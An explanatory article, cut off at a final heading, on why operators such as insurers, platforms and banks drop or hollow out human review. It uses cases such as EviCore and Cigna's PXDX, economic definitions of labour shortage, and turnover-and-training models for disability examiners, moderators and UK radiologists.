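# Shortages of Qualified Human Reviewers and the Removal of Human Checks

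## Human review and the people qualified to do it

Human review is the practice of having a person, the reviewer, check a decision, document, image or alert before or after it takes effect. Social media platforms, health insurers, banks, hospitals and law firms all employ reviewers, who now often check decisions that software has made or proposed. The operator is the organisation that runs the process and decides whether to include human review. A reviewer is qualified if they have the skill, language, licence, office or anything else that the task or the law requires. Operators sometimes remove the check, perhaps because they cannot find enough qualified people or because the people they could find cost more than they want to pay. It is often hard to tell from outside which reason applies.

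### One request, from software to physician

In the autumn of 2021 John Cupp, a 61-year-old former welder in Ohio, became short of breath. A scan showed that his heart was pumping poorly, and his doctor asked for a catheter examination, in which a physician threads a thin tube into the heart to look for blocked arteries. American insurers can make a doctor ask permission before such a procedure, a step called prior authorisation. Cupp's insurer, UnitedHealthcare, had outsourced the decision to EviCore, a subsidiary of the insurer Cigna that does this work for health plans covering about 100 million people. EviCore refused the doctor's request twice.

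In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum used internal documents and interviews with former employees to work out how EviCore generally handles requests. The doctor's office enters data about the patient, and an algorithm turns the data into a score that estimates the chance that the request deserves approval. If the score clears a threshold, the software approves the request without anyone looking at it. Otherwise, the request goes to in-house nurses and doctors, who compare it with the company's medical guidelines. Only a doctor can issue a final denial.

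EviCore can move the threshold for automatic approval, which some insiders called "the dial". A request that scores 80 per cent is approved automatically if the threshold is 75, but goes to a reviewer, who may refuse it, if the threshold is 95. Former employees said that the company sent more requests to review when it was not saving its clients enough money, and fewer when doctors or employers complained about refusals. Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the algorithms are used only to speed up the approval of appropriate care, and that the teams who build them work separately from the reviewers.

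The doctors who review cases at the end of this process work quickly. Gail Miller, a specialist in high-risk pregnancy who joined EviCore in 2018, had to decide at least 15 cases an hour, many of them outside her specialty.

EviCore did approve a cheaper examination for Cupp, a stress test that costs about $315, compared with roughly $3,500 for the catheter examination. He had the stress test in March 2022 and died of cardiac arrest about a day and a half later. ProPublica asked four cardiology experts to review the file. Three thought the catheter examination was appropriate, and one would have started with the stress test. Cases like this, on which competent people disagree, are the main reason for having a human check.

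At EviCore, a person must review a request before the company refuses it, but the company can approve a request without human review. Reviewing refusals protects the patient, while reviewing approvals would protect the insurer's money. Because a request can be refused only after it reaches a person, more human review at EviCore meant more refusals, so a human check does not always favour the person whose case is under review.

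### Three kinds of review work

Content moderation is the largest of the three by number of decisions. Software flags posts that may break the platform's rules. A reviewer checks a flagged post against the written policy, then leaves it up, takes it down or passes it to someone more senior. PwC's *Trust and Safety Outlook 2026* (2026) cites an analysis of the European Union's database of moderation decisions, which found that software makes 97 per cent of detections on the major platforms and carries out more than half of removals with no person involved. These figures count a spam link the same as a veiled threat in a regional dialect, so the human share of the hard cases could be much larger than the totals suggest.

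Insurers decide some claims before treatment, through prior authorisation, as in Cupp's case, and others afterwards. A claim that the insurer may refuse on medical grounds typically goes to a nurse and then to a medical director, a doctor on the insurer's staff. In January 2026, the US government began testing a version of this process in six states, in a trial called WISeR. The trial is part of Medicare, the government's insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and is run by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) tells the private contractors to process requests using "enhanced technology" together with clinicians, and to answer within three days, or two if delay would endanger the patient. Before a contractor refuses a request on medical grounds, a clinician or clinical reviewer must confirm that it fails Medicare's criteria. A contractor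 can also dismiss a request for reasons such as an invalid Medicare number, in which case nobody reviews the medical question.

The third kind of work is examining compliance alerts, mostly in banks. Monitoring software raises an alert when payments follow a pattern that suggests money laundering, or when a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list. An analyst opens the account history, looks for an ordinary explanation, such as a house sale or a common surname, and either closes the alert or sends it to an investigator, who may recommend a report to the authorities. Most alerts are false alarms. Patients can appeal denied claims and users can appeal the removal of their posts, but nobody complains when an analyst wrongly closes an alert on a money launderer, so an operator that cuts back on this kind of review may not learn for years what it has missed.

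Legal document review and the reading of breast-screening images follow the same pattern, with a lawyer or a radiologist in the reviewer's chair.

### What makes a reviewer qualified

The people who do this work fall into three grades, which differ more in who or what sets the entry requirement than in how difficult the cases are.

*Policy-trained reviewers*, who include most front-line moderators, learn the job in weeks. Meta's *How review teams are trained* describes at least 80 hours with a live instructor, followed by practice on a copy of the review system and a report on where the trainee applies the rules inconsistently. Microsoft also trains its reviewers on its own policies and the reasons behind them. The employer writes the rules, decides how much training is enough, and can change either at any time, so it largely creates the qualification for this grade itself. Language is the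 exception, because a reviewer who doesn't already speak Burmese won't learn it in 80 hours of training.

*Experienced analysts* take months or years to develop. They include bank investigators and the senior moderators who handle organised abuse or rule on cases that no written policy covers. Microsoft gives extra training to the specialised teams that deal with child sexual exploitation. PwC expects demand to grow for specialists such as pharmacologists and financial compliance professionals, who can judge whether an AI system's output meets the standards of their field. Usually no statute sets how long analysts must have practised, and they qualify by skill. An analyst who has seen a few hundred laundering schemes can spot one in a case that a newcomer would close. An operator can hire such people from a competitor or wait for its own staff to gain experience.

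*Licensed professionals* are the doctors, nurses and lawyers whose authority to decide comes from outside the operator. CMS's *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025) cites a federal regulation covering Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run. Before such a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another health professional "with appropriate expertise" must review the decision. CMS also requires an appropriately licensed clinician to review every refusal in the WISeR trial. Because these rules set the reviewer's qualifications, an operator short of doctors may not use an analyst instead, even a good one.

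The qualifications a reviewer needs depend more on the decision than on the case. At EviCore, software can approve a request for a scan without human review, but the company needs a doctor to refuse the same request. An operator can therefore change how many licensed reviewers it needs by changing which decisions it makes.

### How a check can disappear

The simplest way to cut human checks is full removal, where no person judges any individual case. PwC gives the example of enforcing basic rules against spam and against known images of child abuse, which software recognises by a digital fingerprint. People still monitor the system's overall performance but do not review individual posts.

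Some operators remove human review only for low-risk cases and keep it for the rest. EviCore does this with its automatic approvals, as do some Medicare Advantage plans, which told CMS that they approve certain requests almost instantly where the coverage criteria are very clear. The operator has to decide what counts as low risk, and for whom. A request that is safe for the insurer to approve without a doctor is usually safe for the patient too. Banks can't rely on a similar overlap, because an alert that the software rates as low-risk may come from activity that a careful criminal designed to look that way.

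A check can also shrink from two people to one. Many European breast-screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each image independently. If software does one of the readings, a radiologist still reads every woman's image, but there is no second radiologist to catch what the first one misses.

In nominal review, reviewers stay in place and sign off each case but have too little time or information to judge it. The clearest example is PXDX, a Cigna system that ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described in 2023. It compares each claim with a list of the tests that the company accepts for each diagnosis and flags mismatches for refusal. Doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one former Cigna doctor, who put the time at ten seconds for fifty claims. Over two months in 2022, the company's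 doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One claim was for a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency. The patient, a physician, kept appealing until an outside doctor read the record and found the test justified, seven months after the blood was drawn. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It said the description of doctors refusing claims unexamined was incorrect, but declined to give details.

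Researchers have begun to say what a real check would need. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write that an organisation has to deliberately assign and train people for oversight, and that those people need both the understanding to see that something is wrong and the power to change it. Without that power, they warn, reviewers are responsible for preventing harm but have only an illusion of control. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the name "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which reviewers have no practical capacity for independent judgment because they lack time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentive. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is, but it proposes ways to detect it. An auditor can count how often reviewers override the software, plant errors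 to see how many the reviewers find, and measure the average review time per case, a test that PXDX clearly fails.

Nominal review is hard to detect by counting checks, because the records look complete. Every claim has a doctor's signature, and the law requiring a doctor's review may appear to have been obeyed.

### Scarcity or cost

Operators may drop human checks because they cannot get reviewers or because reviewers cost too much. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PXDX, cited cost for that system and did not say that doctors were unavailable. He told ProPublica that having doctors examine each refusal would mean hiring many more medical directors, and "that adds administrative expense to medicine."

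At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At four minutes each, the pace EviCore set for Gail Miller, they would have taken 20,000 hours, or roughly sixty doctors working full time for the two months. Sixty doctors would be expensive, but it seems unlikely that an insurer with 18 million members could not have found them at any salary. Cost is a better explanation than a shortage of doctors. Former executives said a proper refusal cost up to a few hundred dollars, and most of the tests on the PXDX list cost only a few hundred dollars themselves. Muney said that before PXDX, it was cheaper for Cigna to pay such claims. This evidence comes from one company, and largely from people who had left it, so it cannot show whether the same is true of banks or moderation.

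Other evidence of a shortage is less clear. In February 2026 CMS told Genzeon, its WISeR contractor in New Jersey, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them 23 days old against a target of three. A shortage of clinicians could explain the backlog, but Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (2026) reports that the contractors who replied to such complaints mostly blamed a rushed start, and one called its troubles technical. PwC says that the specialised skills for moderation "remain scarce", but it is a consultancy that advises companies on this problem. Its survey found that 85 per cent of US respondents believe new technologies and harms are outrunning organisations' ability to respond, which is a measure of opinion and not a count of unfilled posts. PwC also says that running AI at scale is not automatically cheaper than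 employing people, so a platform may automate for speed even where it saves no money.

The two explanations overlap, since scarce people are usually expensive, and economists use the word "shortage" for something narrower than a high price. Still, an operator that could hire enough reviewers by paying more needs a different remedy from one that couldn't hire enough before the deadline at any salary. If supply is the limit, a government can pay for training places or change the licensing rules so that more people may do the work. If it only orders operators to put a doctor on every case, the result will be a backlog or reviews as short as 1.2 seconds per claim. If the operator has chosen to limit its costs, such an order may work, provided that someone checks how long the doctor spends on each case. Changing what the operator earns from a refusal may also work. Training more doctors would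 do little, because the operator was not trying to hire them.

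## The difference between a shortage and a high price

Employers, planners and economists use the word "shortage" in at least four senses, and a profession can be short of people in one sense but not in another. Much of the careful thinking about the word dates from the 1950s, when American companies and government agencies complained that they could not hire enough engineers. This puzzled economists, because an employer who wants more engineers can usually offer more money. The economists Freeman and Salzman describe the debate as being about what a shortage could mean when wages are free to move.

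### Four meanings of shortage

In the plainest sense, a shortage means *unfilled vacancies at current pay*. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, describes a labour shortage as firms wanting to hire more workers than they can find at the wage they are paying. Suppose an insurer advertises five jobs for medical directors at $300,000 a year and fills three. It is two doctors short at that salary, but we can't tell from this how many it would be short at $350,000.

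In the textbook account, such vacancies soon disappear. Employers raise pay, more people apply, and some employers decide they can manage with fewer workers. Economists can therefore look for past shortages in pay records, as Blank and Stigler (1957) did in *A General View of the Technological Professions* and the chapters that follow it. Folk (1968), in *The Shortage of Scientists and Engineers*, quotes their definition of a shortage, in which the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want "at the salaries paid in the recent past". Such a shortage should raise pay relative to other occupations. Blank and Stigler found that engineers' relative pay had mostly fallen since the start of the century, and concluded that there had been no shortage up to 1955. They dismissed a small rise after 1950 as a minor departure from the trend.

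Critics of Blank and Stigler replied that nobody had complained about a shortage before the Korean War, so the years after 1950 were what mattered. With two more years of data, the economist W. Lee Hansen found that the rise had continued. Folk wrote that Blank and Stigler "simply published too soon." Their definition also has the odd consequence that reviewers whose pay is very high but steady are not in short supply, even if employers complain about the cost.

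In *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises*, Arrow and Capron (1959) gave the name *dynamic shortage* to a state in which vacancies persist even though pay is rising. Demand keeps growing and employers raise pay only after a delay, so by the time pay is high enough to have filled last year's posts, there are more posts to fill. Arrow's 1958 paper models this for many linked occupations at once, but the version for a single occupation is simple. Let X be the shortage in weekly hours. Each year employers raise the hourly rate by k dollars for every missing hour, each extra dollar narrows the gap by m hours, and growth in demand widens it by e hours. The shortage then changes by e − mkX a year and settles where the two effects cancel, at X = e ÷ (mk).

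In an invented example, demand for physician review grows by 60 weekly hours each year, each extra dollar of hourly pay closes 4 hours of the shortage, and employers raise hourly pay each year by 25 cents for every missing hour. The shortage grows to 60 hours and stays there. Pay then rises by $15 a year, which closes as many hours as the growth in demand opens, but it is always $15, or one year's raise, below the level that would end the shortage. If employers reacted twice as fast, the shortage would settle at 30 hours, but pay would still rise by $15 a year. Arrow proves that, in general, the long-run speed at which pay rises depends only on supply and demand, while the size of the shortage also depends on how quickly employers react. Rising pay alone therefore doesn't show how many posts are empty.

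Employers have several reasons to react slowly. Folk points out that they often don't know the right salary, since pay surveys give only broad ranges, and that company rules cap what a manager may offer. A firm that pays below the going rate also keeps many of its experienced staff for a while, so the damage is gradual and affects quality first. Some employers never catch up. American schools in the 1950s paid all teachers on one scale and could not offer mathematics teachers more, so unqualified people taught a substantial part of the classes. Folk calls this a "controlled price" shortage. Other employers stop trying to fill the vacancies and redesign the work to need fewer trained people. If that work includes human review, the redesign could remove the check, and a slow response on pay would be enough to cause this.

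The third meaning, a *needs-based shortfall*, is defined without reference to pay. A planner estimates how many people the work requires and subtracts the number in post. In the early 1960s the US Bureau of Labor Statistics used this method to project that the country would lack 267,000 engineers by 1970. Folk found the figure hard to interpret. Vacancies would never reach that number, because employers would start bidding against each other after the first few, and some would then make do with fewer engineers. A needs-based shortfall can therefore be large while vacancies are few. The measure can still be meaningful, since patients can need doctors whom no hospital has the money to employ, but the size of the gap depends on the planner's standard of what is enough.

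A *binding supply limit*, the strictest of the four, exists when no pay the operator could offer would bring in enough qualified hours before the deadline. Whether a limit binds depends partly on who counts as qualified. In the 1940s the number of American engineers grew by about 333,000, before subtracting deaths and retirements, but engineering schools produced only 192,100 graduates. Blank and Stigler infer that most of the other recruits learned the work on the job. They could not settle how many engineers there were, because the census counted 540,000 in 1950 and the professional societies, which had stricter requirements, counted about 400,000. A social media platform short of moderators can loosen its requirements in the same way, but an insurer that needs licensed doctors cannot.

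### How a price turns into a limit

Take an insurer that needs 750 hours of physician review a week and gets 500 by paying $150 an hour. (These figures are invented too.) The pay that would bring in the other 250 hours depends on the supply elasticity, which is the percentage rise in hours offered for a one per cent rise in pay. If the elasticity is the same at every level of pay, then

required pay = current pay × (hours needed ÷ hours now)^(1 ÷ elasticity).

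With an elasticity of 0.5 the insurer must multiply its pay by 1.5^(1 ÷ 0.5), or 2.25, which comes to $337.50 an hour.

The extra hours cost more than $337.50 each, because the doctors who already work for $150 will want the new rate as well. The weekly bill rises from $75,000 to $253,125. That increase is $712.50 for each of the 250 hours gained, or about $178 for a 15-minute review. The result varies widely with the elasticity used.

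| Supply elasticity | Hourly pay needed | Cost of each extra hour | Cost of each extra 15-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $184 | $251 | $63 |
| 1 | $225 | $375 | $94 |
| 0.5 | $337.50 | $712.50 | $178 |
| 0.2 | $1,139 | $3,117 | $779 |
| 0.1 | $8,650 | $25,649 | $6,412 |

On paper, reviewers are still available even in the last row, where pay has risen by a factor of 1.5^10, or about 58. But an insurer also compares the cost of a review with the money at stake. A $178 review of a claim for a $350 blood test, like the vitamin D test that Cigna refused, covers its cost only if the insurer refuses more than half of such claims. For a $3,500 catheter examination, it has to refuse only about one in twenty. At $6,412, neither review is worth doing, even if the insurer refuses every request. An operator in that position will say that it cannot get doctors, and for practical purposes it will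 be right. But the review costs more than it is worth to that operator, and somebody with more at stake would still pay for it.

The formula is unreliable at that end of the table anyway. The number of licensed doctors and the hours in their week are limited, and some doctors work less when the rate rises. At some level of pay the hours stop increasing, and supply is then limited in the strict sense.

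The insurer could save money by paying the higher rate only for the additional hours, through overtime or an agency. If the existing doctors stayed at $150, each extra review would cost about $84 instead of $178. But those doctors can see what the agency pays, and some may move to it.

The elasticity of supply also depends on who is hiring and how long they can wait. One insurer can attract doctors from hospitals and rival insurers, so the supply it faces is far more elastic than the national supply. Most of that advantage disappears if every insurer tries to expand at once. A WISeR contractor with three days to answer a request can use only doctors who are already licensed and available, but over fifteen years higher pay might bring more people into medicine.

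High pay might also fail to bring in more people. Folk judged the short-run response of engineers and scientists to pay to be "negligible", and even the slower response was uneven. Engineers' relative pay rose for a decade, yet engineering's share of new male college students was lower in 1964, at 10.4 per cent, than in earlier periods. Over much the same years, mathematics took a growing share of degrees. Folk's evidence is old and concerns other professions, so it can't be used to put a number in the formula for physicians, but it is a reason to doubt that high pay always works.

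### Testing the definitions on British radiologists

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, published in June 2026, covers every radiology department in the UK. It puts the shortfall of consultants, the senior doctors who have finished specialist training, at 2,313 full-time equivalents, or 32 per cent of the roughly 7,200 the College thinks the country needs. This is a needs-based shortfall, an estimate of how many more radiologists it would take to meet demand within their contracted hours. It would be the same if the National Health Service (NHS) had no money to hire any of them.

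The need for radiologists depends partly on how doctors practise. The UK has 10.3 radiologists per 100,000 people, the European Union 12.7 and Sweden 27, but Swedes are unlikely to need more than twice as much radiology as the British. The College says that British doctors order too many scans that do not help the patient, and every such scan adds to the measured shortfall. Even so, more than a million scans missed the 28-day target for a report in 2024/25, and 79 per cent of the heads of radiology departments knew of patients who had got worse because of delays caused by staff shortages. A separate review for NHS England concluded in 2020 that England alone would need another 2,000 radiologists by 2025, but the NHS has since added fewer than half that many.

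Counting vacancies gives a much smaller figure. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Workforce Census 2024* found 470 full-time-equivalent consultant vacancies, compared with the College's estimated shortfall of 1,953, so about three-quarters of the shortfall had no vacant post. The two measures have also followed different trends. The vacancy rate was 10 per cent in 2021, barely changed in five years according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology census reveals true scale of staff shortages in UK*, and 9 per cent in 2024. The needs-based shortfall has more than doubled over the past decade.

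In 2024, two-thirds of the trusts and health boards that run NHS hospitals had at least one radiology post that had been empty for a year or more. The vacancy rate was 20 per cent in small departments and 6 per cent in large ones. The small departments, at least, had a shortage in Arrow's sense.

It is harder to establish whether there is a dynamic shortage. Demand is growing faster than supply, since complex scans in England rose by 9 per cent in the latest year and the UK's consultant workforce by 4.3 per cent. But in Arrow and Capron's mechanism pay rises in response, and the census covers posts and scans, not pay. NHS consultants are on national pay scales, so a hospital in the North East of England, where the shortfall is 43 per cent, has little room to outbid one in London, where it is 22 per cent. In this respect radiologists look more like the mathematics teachers than the engineers.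 Hospitals can get around the scales by paying for overtime, temporary doctors and outside companies, and their spending on these has risen by 12 per cent a year for five years. Some of that growth must come from sending out more scans, so it is only weak evidence that hospitals are paying more for an hour of a radiologist's time.

### Candidates, training places or budgets

Radiology training has plenty of applicants. According to the Royal College of Radiologists, hospitals have filled 99 per cent or more of first-year training posts every year since at least 2013. Competition has increased from about four applicants per post in 2013 to eleven in 2025. Doctors can apply to several specialties at once, so eleven applicants per post does not mean ten lost radiologists, but training could clearly expand without running out of candidates.

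Training places are scarcer, and money is a large part of the reason. English trusts must pay half the annual cost of each post, and they do not always take up the posts on offer. In the rest of the UK, central bodies pay the full cost, and the College says the problem is much smaller there. But the census found a shortfall of 33 per cent in England and 28 per cent in each of the other nations, a smaller difference than one would expect if the funding rule were the main cause. Northern Ireland's trainee numbers have been shrinking even though its posts are fully funded. Trainees also need consultants to teach them, and 83 per cent of department heads worry that understaffing is harming training. More money would not immediately produce more teaching time, so this part of the limit is a real shortage of people, though it too results from earlier decisions about how many to train.

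The most direct evidence is about budgets. In 2025, 38 per cent of radiology departments had a hiring freeze, twice the share in 2024. Some freezes covered only new posts, while others stopped departments from replacing people who left. The College's briefing *The state of the diagnostic imaging and cancer workforce in England* (2026) attributes the freezes to a "short-term effort to balance budgets". A hospital whose only problem was finding a radiologist would have no reason to freeze hiring, although managers may find it easiest to freeze a post that has already been empty for a year. One radiologist told the census that they passed their final examinations in March 2025 but didn't find a job until December, because several positions had lost their funding.

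The Royal College of Radiologists has reported that funded consultant vacancies fell from 518 to 152 in 2024 because of financial pressure. The figure of 152 doesn't match the 470 in that year's census, and the College may have been counting different things. If the lower figure is right, there were fewer funded vacancies than the 264 radiologists who finished training that year.

Budgets limit hiring more in some hospitals than in others. Freezes were more common in teaching hospitals (48 per cent) than in small acute hospitals (33 per cent), but the needs-based shortfall was worse in the small ones (43 per cent against 30). A teaching hospital may have no post for the candidates it attracts, while a small hospital may be unable to find anyone for a post it can fund. National totals hide this difference, and a remedy for one hospital may not help the other.

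### Whether the consultants exist

In 2025, hospitals spent £362 million on outsourcing, overtime and temporary doctors to cover the shortage of radiologists. The Royal College of Radiologists says this would pay the salaries of 3,033 consultants, more than the whole shortfall. Two-thirds of the money went on outsourcing, in which private companies report scans remotely. The College concludes that the NHS should employ more radiologists instead.

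The College is a professional body that campaigns for more posts, and its page *State of the workforce* says that the census "helps shape our campaigning". The figures come from every department in the country, so this is no reason to dismiss them. The campaign is not simply self-interested either, since a profession that wanted to raise its pay would keep its numbers down. But the figures need checking. According to the census, 10 per cent more training places would close half of the UK shortfall in ten years, while the Royal College of Radiologists' briefing for England says that the same increase would cut the shortfall there by 90 per cent. England accounts for about 2,000 of the 2,313 missing doctors, so it is hard to see how both can be right.

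The comparison with salaries is roughly right as accounting, since £362 million divided by 3,033 is about £119,000 each, before pensions and other employment costs. But it doesn't show that 3,033 radiologists are available to hire. Overtime pays for extra hours from people the NHS already employs. Outsourcing often does too, because about three in ten NHS consultants also read scans part-time for private companies. In terms of the insurer example, hospitals are paying a premium for extra hours without raising everyone's salary, and their own staff work many of those hours.

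By a rough count, well under 2,313 consultants could be hired today. Some 654 consultants do most of their work for the private companies. If every part-time NHS consultant worked full time, the NHS would gain about 9 per cent, or roughly 400 full-time equivalents. A year's output of new radiologists, about 264 on the 2024 figure, would bring the total to some 1,300. That estimate is generous, because many of the 654 already read NHS scans, so hiring them would mostly move the work from one employer to another, and most new radiologists find consultant posts within a year or so. The 466 full-time equivalents working as temporary consultants are already in the workforce count, so giving them permanent contracts would add nobody.

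The other source of radiologists is abroad, where 38 per cent of UK consultants took their first medical degree. A high enough salary would presumably attract some from Italy or Sweden, but the Royal College of Radiologists warns of a global shortage and expects overseas recruitment to yield less over time. Even in the premium market, some outsourcing companies are already overwhelmed, according to the College, which sees a limit to how much extra capacity hospitals can buy.

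Whether the budget or the supply of consultants limits hiring therefore depends on how many radiologists the NHS tries to hire, and how soon. For the next few hundred posts the limit is the budget, since some qualified people are looking for work and hospitals have frozen the jobs. If the NHS tried to hire all 2,313 within a year or two, the limit would very probably be the supply of consultants. Any single hospital could still fill its posts by outbidding its neighbours, if the rules allowed it, but hospitals could not all fill their posts this way. Over a longer period the number of training places matters most, because a new radiologist takes more than five years to train. Last year the NHS gained a net 182 consultants, and at that rate it would take more than twelve years to fill the gap, even if the demand for scans stopped growing. In a statement quoted in Healthcare Management's *Challenges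 facing radiology and clinical oncology laid bare*, the College conceded that "we are unlikely to train enough people to plug the workforce shortfall", and that the NHS would also have to make better use of the radiologists it has.

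## Training time and turnover

A radiologist trains for more than five years and a moderator for a few weeks, but either workforce shrinks unless new people finish training as fast as trained ones leave. How many people an operator must hire depends on the training lag (the time between hiring a person and that person reviewing cases unaided) and on turnover (the share of staff who leave in a period for any reason). An operator that can't hire fast enough ends up with fewer trained reviewers than it planned for, even if it can afford to pay them.

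### Hiring enough to stand still

Suppose an operator hires h people a month, and that trainees and trained staff alike leave at a monthly rate q. Of the people who joined t months ago, a fraction e^(−qt) remain. Training takes T months. Once hiring has been steady for long enough, the trained reviewers are all the people who joined more than T months ago and have stayed. Adding them up (the integral of h·e^(−qt) from T onwards) gives

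trained staff = h·e^(−qT) ÷ q.

Everyone who joined more recently is a trainee, and the same sum from 0 to T gives h·(1 − e^(−qT)) ÷ q of them.

If 5 per cent of moderators and trainees leave each month and training takes two months, an operator must hire 1,000 × 0.05 × e^0.1, or about 55 people a month (663 a year), to keep 1,000 trained moderators. Each month, about 50 of the hires replace trained moderators who leave, and about five replace trainees who leave before they finish. About 105 trainees are on the payroll at any time.

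If turnover falls to 2.5 per cent a month, the operator needs only 26 hires a month, but if it instead cuts training to one month, it still needs 53. Either change roughly halves the number of trainees. An operator short of recruits should concentrate on keeping its staff, while one short of trainers gains about as much from a shorter course as from lower turnover. If the operator could find only 40 suitable recruits a month, its trained staff would settle at 724.

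The formula does not account for new starters often leaving faster than established staff, but the effect is fairly small. If trainees left at 10 per cent a month instead of 5, the operator would need 61 hires a month instead of 55. A more serious omission is the time spent on training, because in most of these jobs experienced reviewers do the teaching and review fewer cases as a result. The formula also assumes that the number of cases stays the same and that hiring continues without interruption.

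### Disability examiners

Some of the best figures on training time and turnover come from the offices that decide American disability claims. The Social Security Administration (SSA) funds these offices, but the states run them and employ the examiners, who read applicants' medical records and decide whether they are disabled under the law. According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Staffing, Productivity, and Processing Times at State Disability Determination Services* (2025), an average of 19 per cent of full-time examiners left each year between 2019 and 2023. The rate peaked at 25 per cent in 2022 and fell to 16 per cent in 2024. New examiners typically train for a year, but it takes about two years for them to increase the number of cases an office clears, because experienced colleagues often have to reduce or stop their own casework to teach them.

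With 19 per cent turnover and a year's training, the formula predicts that trainees will make up 17 per cent of examiners. The auditors listed turnover and the share of trainees for every state and the District of Columbia, and the prediction is within five percentage points of the actual share in 32 of the 51. In Louisiana, where 43 per cent of examiners left each year, the predicted and actual shares were both 35 per cent. Idaho had twice as many trainees as predicted, and the District of Columbia lost about 16 per cent of its examiners a year but had no trainees. Montana had the highest turnover in the country. The audit gives its rate as 44.8 per cent in one place and 62.8 per cent in another, but its share of trainees, 54 per cent, is above the prediction on either figure. States set their own training requirements, which may explain some of the errors.

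Uneven hiring probably accounts for others. A state office needs SSA's permission to hire, which often arrives late in the financial year and typically lapses at the end of it. In New Jersey the state's own hiring process takes nine months, and managers in many offices said they had lost posts because the permission ran out before they could fill them. When permission comes after a long gap, an office hires many people at once and has few experienced examiners left to teach them. Directors of these offices told the Social Security Advisory Board (2025) that the job requires "soft" skills that are hard to find among applicants, but also that recruiting is easier when posts can stay open longer. Some of the apparent shortage of candidates is therefore due to offices having too little time to recruit.

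Pay also affects turnover. Many states set examiners' pay by grouping them with jobs that once resembled theirs but need less technical training. Alaska's examiners earned up to 25 per cent less than those elsewhere, and a review of their job grade that began in 2022 was still going on in November 2024. Vermont regraded the job and added a career ladder, and its turnover was 4.6 per cent, tied with Rhode Island's for the lowest in the country. GAO's *Social Security Administration* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, had already put examiner turnover at about twice that of federal employees doing similar work. Two-thirds of the directors GAO surveyed blamed stressful workloads and uncompetitive salaries.

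The damage done by turnover is harder to estimate. Between 2019 and 2023, the number of experienced examiners fell by 11 per cent and the average wait for a decision rose from 121 to 219 days. But the largest fall in output per worker came in 2020, when the pandemic began and turnover was at its lowest. Comparisons between states are also mixed. Vermont and Rhode Island had the shortest waits in the country, yet Vermont's output per worker was the second lowest. Texas had the highest output per worker and lost 27 per cent of its examiners a year. A fast pace may drive people out, or the busiest offices may be in places where other jobs are available.

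SSA kept human examiners in the process. The number of undecided claims grew to more than 1.1 million, and in 2024 the agency simplified the decision, for instance by having examiners look at five years of an applicant's past work instead of fifteen. Delay was possible because it mostly hurt the applicants.

### Moderators

The public figures for moderators are much weaker, and they come mostly from employers, unions and vendors. Meta's minimum of 80 hours of instruction, followed by practice, suggests that the two months in the worked example is somewhat long. UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, based on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than forty workers in six countries, reports that many received only a basic orientation before they had to handle distressing material. The union campaigns for better training, so it has an interest in this finding, but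 one would also expect an employer that replaces people often to keep training short.

ROI Call Center Solutions' *Scaling Content Moderation for Growing Companies* cites an unnamed study which found that most moderators at outsourcing firms stay less than a year. If that is right and people leave at a steady rate, at least 5.8 per cent leave each month, slightly more than in the example. But a vendor's blog citing an unnamed study is weak evidence, and turnover probably varies a great deal between sites.

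Two of the formula's assumptions also hold less well in moderation. The first is that people need training only once. A moderator in Colombia told the union that the quality standard changes every month, and after each change experienced staff have to learn again for a while. The second is that a given number of staff can review a given number of cases. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year, and that people kept up by watching at double or triple speed. Raising targets like this lets an operator avoid hiring, but the reviewing starts to resemble nominal review.

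With training this short, a platform that finds enough recruits can rebuild its trained workforce within months. If a platform has lacked moderators for a year or more, training time is unlikely to be the reason.

### Radiologists

Radiology has the opposite combination, long training and few leavers. The Royal College of Radiologists puts the mean length of specialty training in the UK at 5.8 years (the median is 5.4), up from 5.3 in 2006–10, partly because more trainees work part-time or take time out for research. In 2025, 3.1 per cent of consultants left the NHS, not counting temporary staff. That rate may soon rise, because the College expects 21 per cent of consultants to retire within five years, an average of more than 4 per cent a year from retirement alone.

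Putting each group's figures into the formula gives the following results for a workforce of constant size.

| Workforce | Training lag | Turnover | Hires a year per 1,000 trained staff | Trainees per 1,000 trained staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderators (worked example) | 2 months | 5% a month | 663 | 105 |
| Disability examiners (SSA Office of the Inspector General) | 1 year | 19% a year | 230 | 209 |
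| UK consultant radiologists (Royal College of Radiologists) | 5.8 years | 3.1% a year | 37 | 197 |

Radiologists and examiners need almost the same number of trainees, because that number depends only on turnover multiplied by training time. Operators differ mainly in how quickly they can add staff. To gain 100 moderators, the operator in the example hires about 110 people and waits two months, whereas the NHS has to wait almost six years for an extra radiologist.

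The number of complex scans that radiologists read, such as CT and MRI, grew by an average of 5.9 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate, demand will rise by about 39 per cent before a trainee who starts today qualifies. People already in training will become consultants during those years, but if the consultant workforce keeps growing at its recent 3.9 per cent a year, each consultant will still have about 12 per cent more scans to read.

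If the workforce also has to grow at a rate g, more trainees are needed, and q + g replaces q in the formula. To keep up with 5.9 per cent growth in demand, about 150 doctors would have to start training each year for every 1,000 consultants, compared with 37 to replace leavers. The UK's 2,137 trainees imply a yearly intake of very roughly 80 to 100 per 1,000 consultants, far more than replacement requires but well short of the number needed to match the growth in scans.

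### Why more training first means less review

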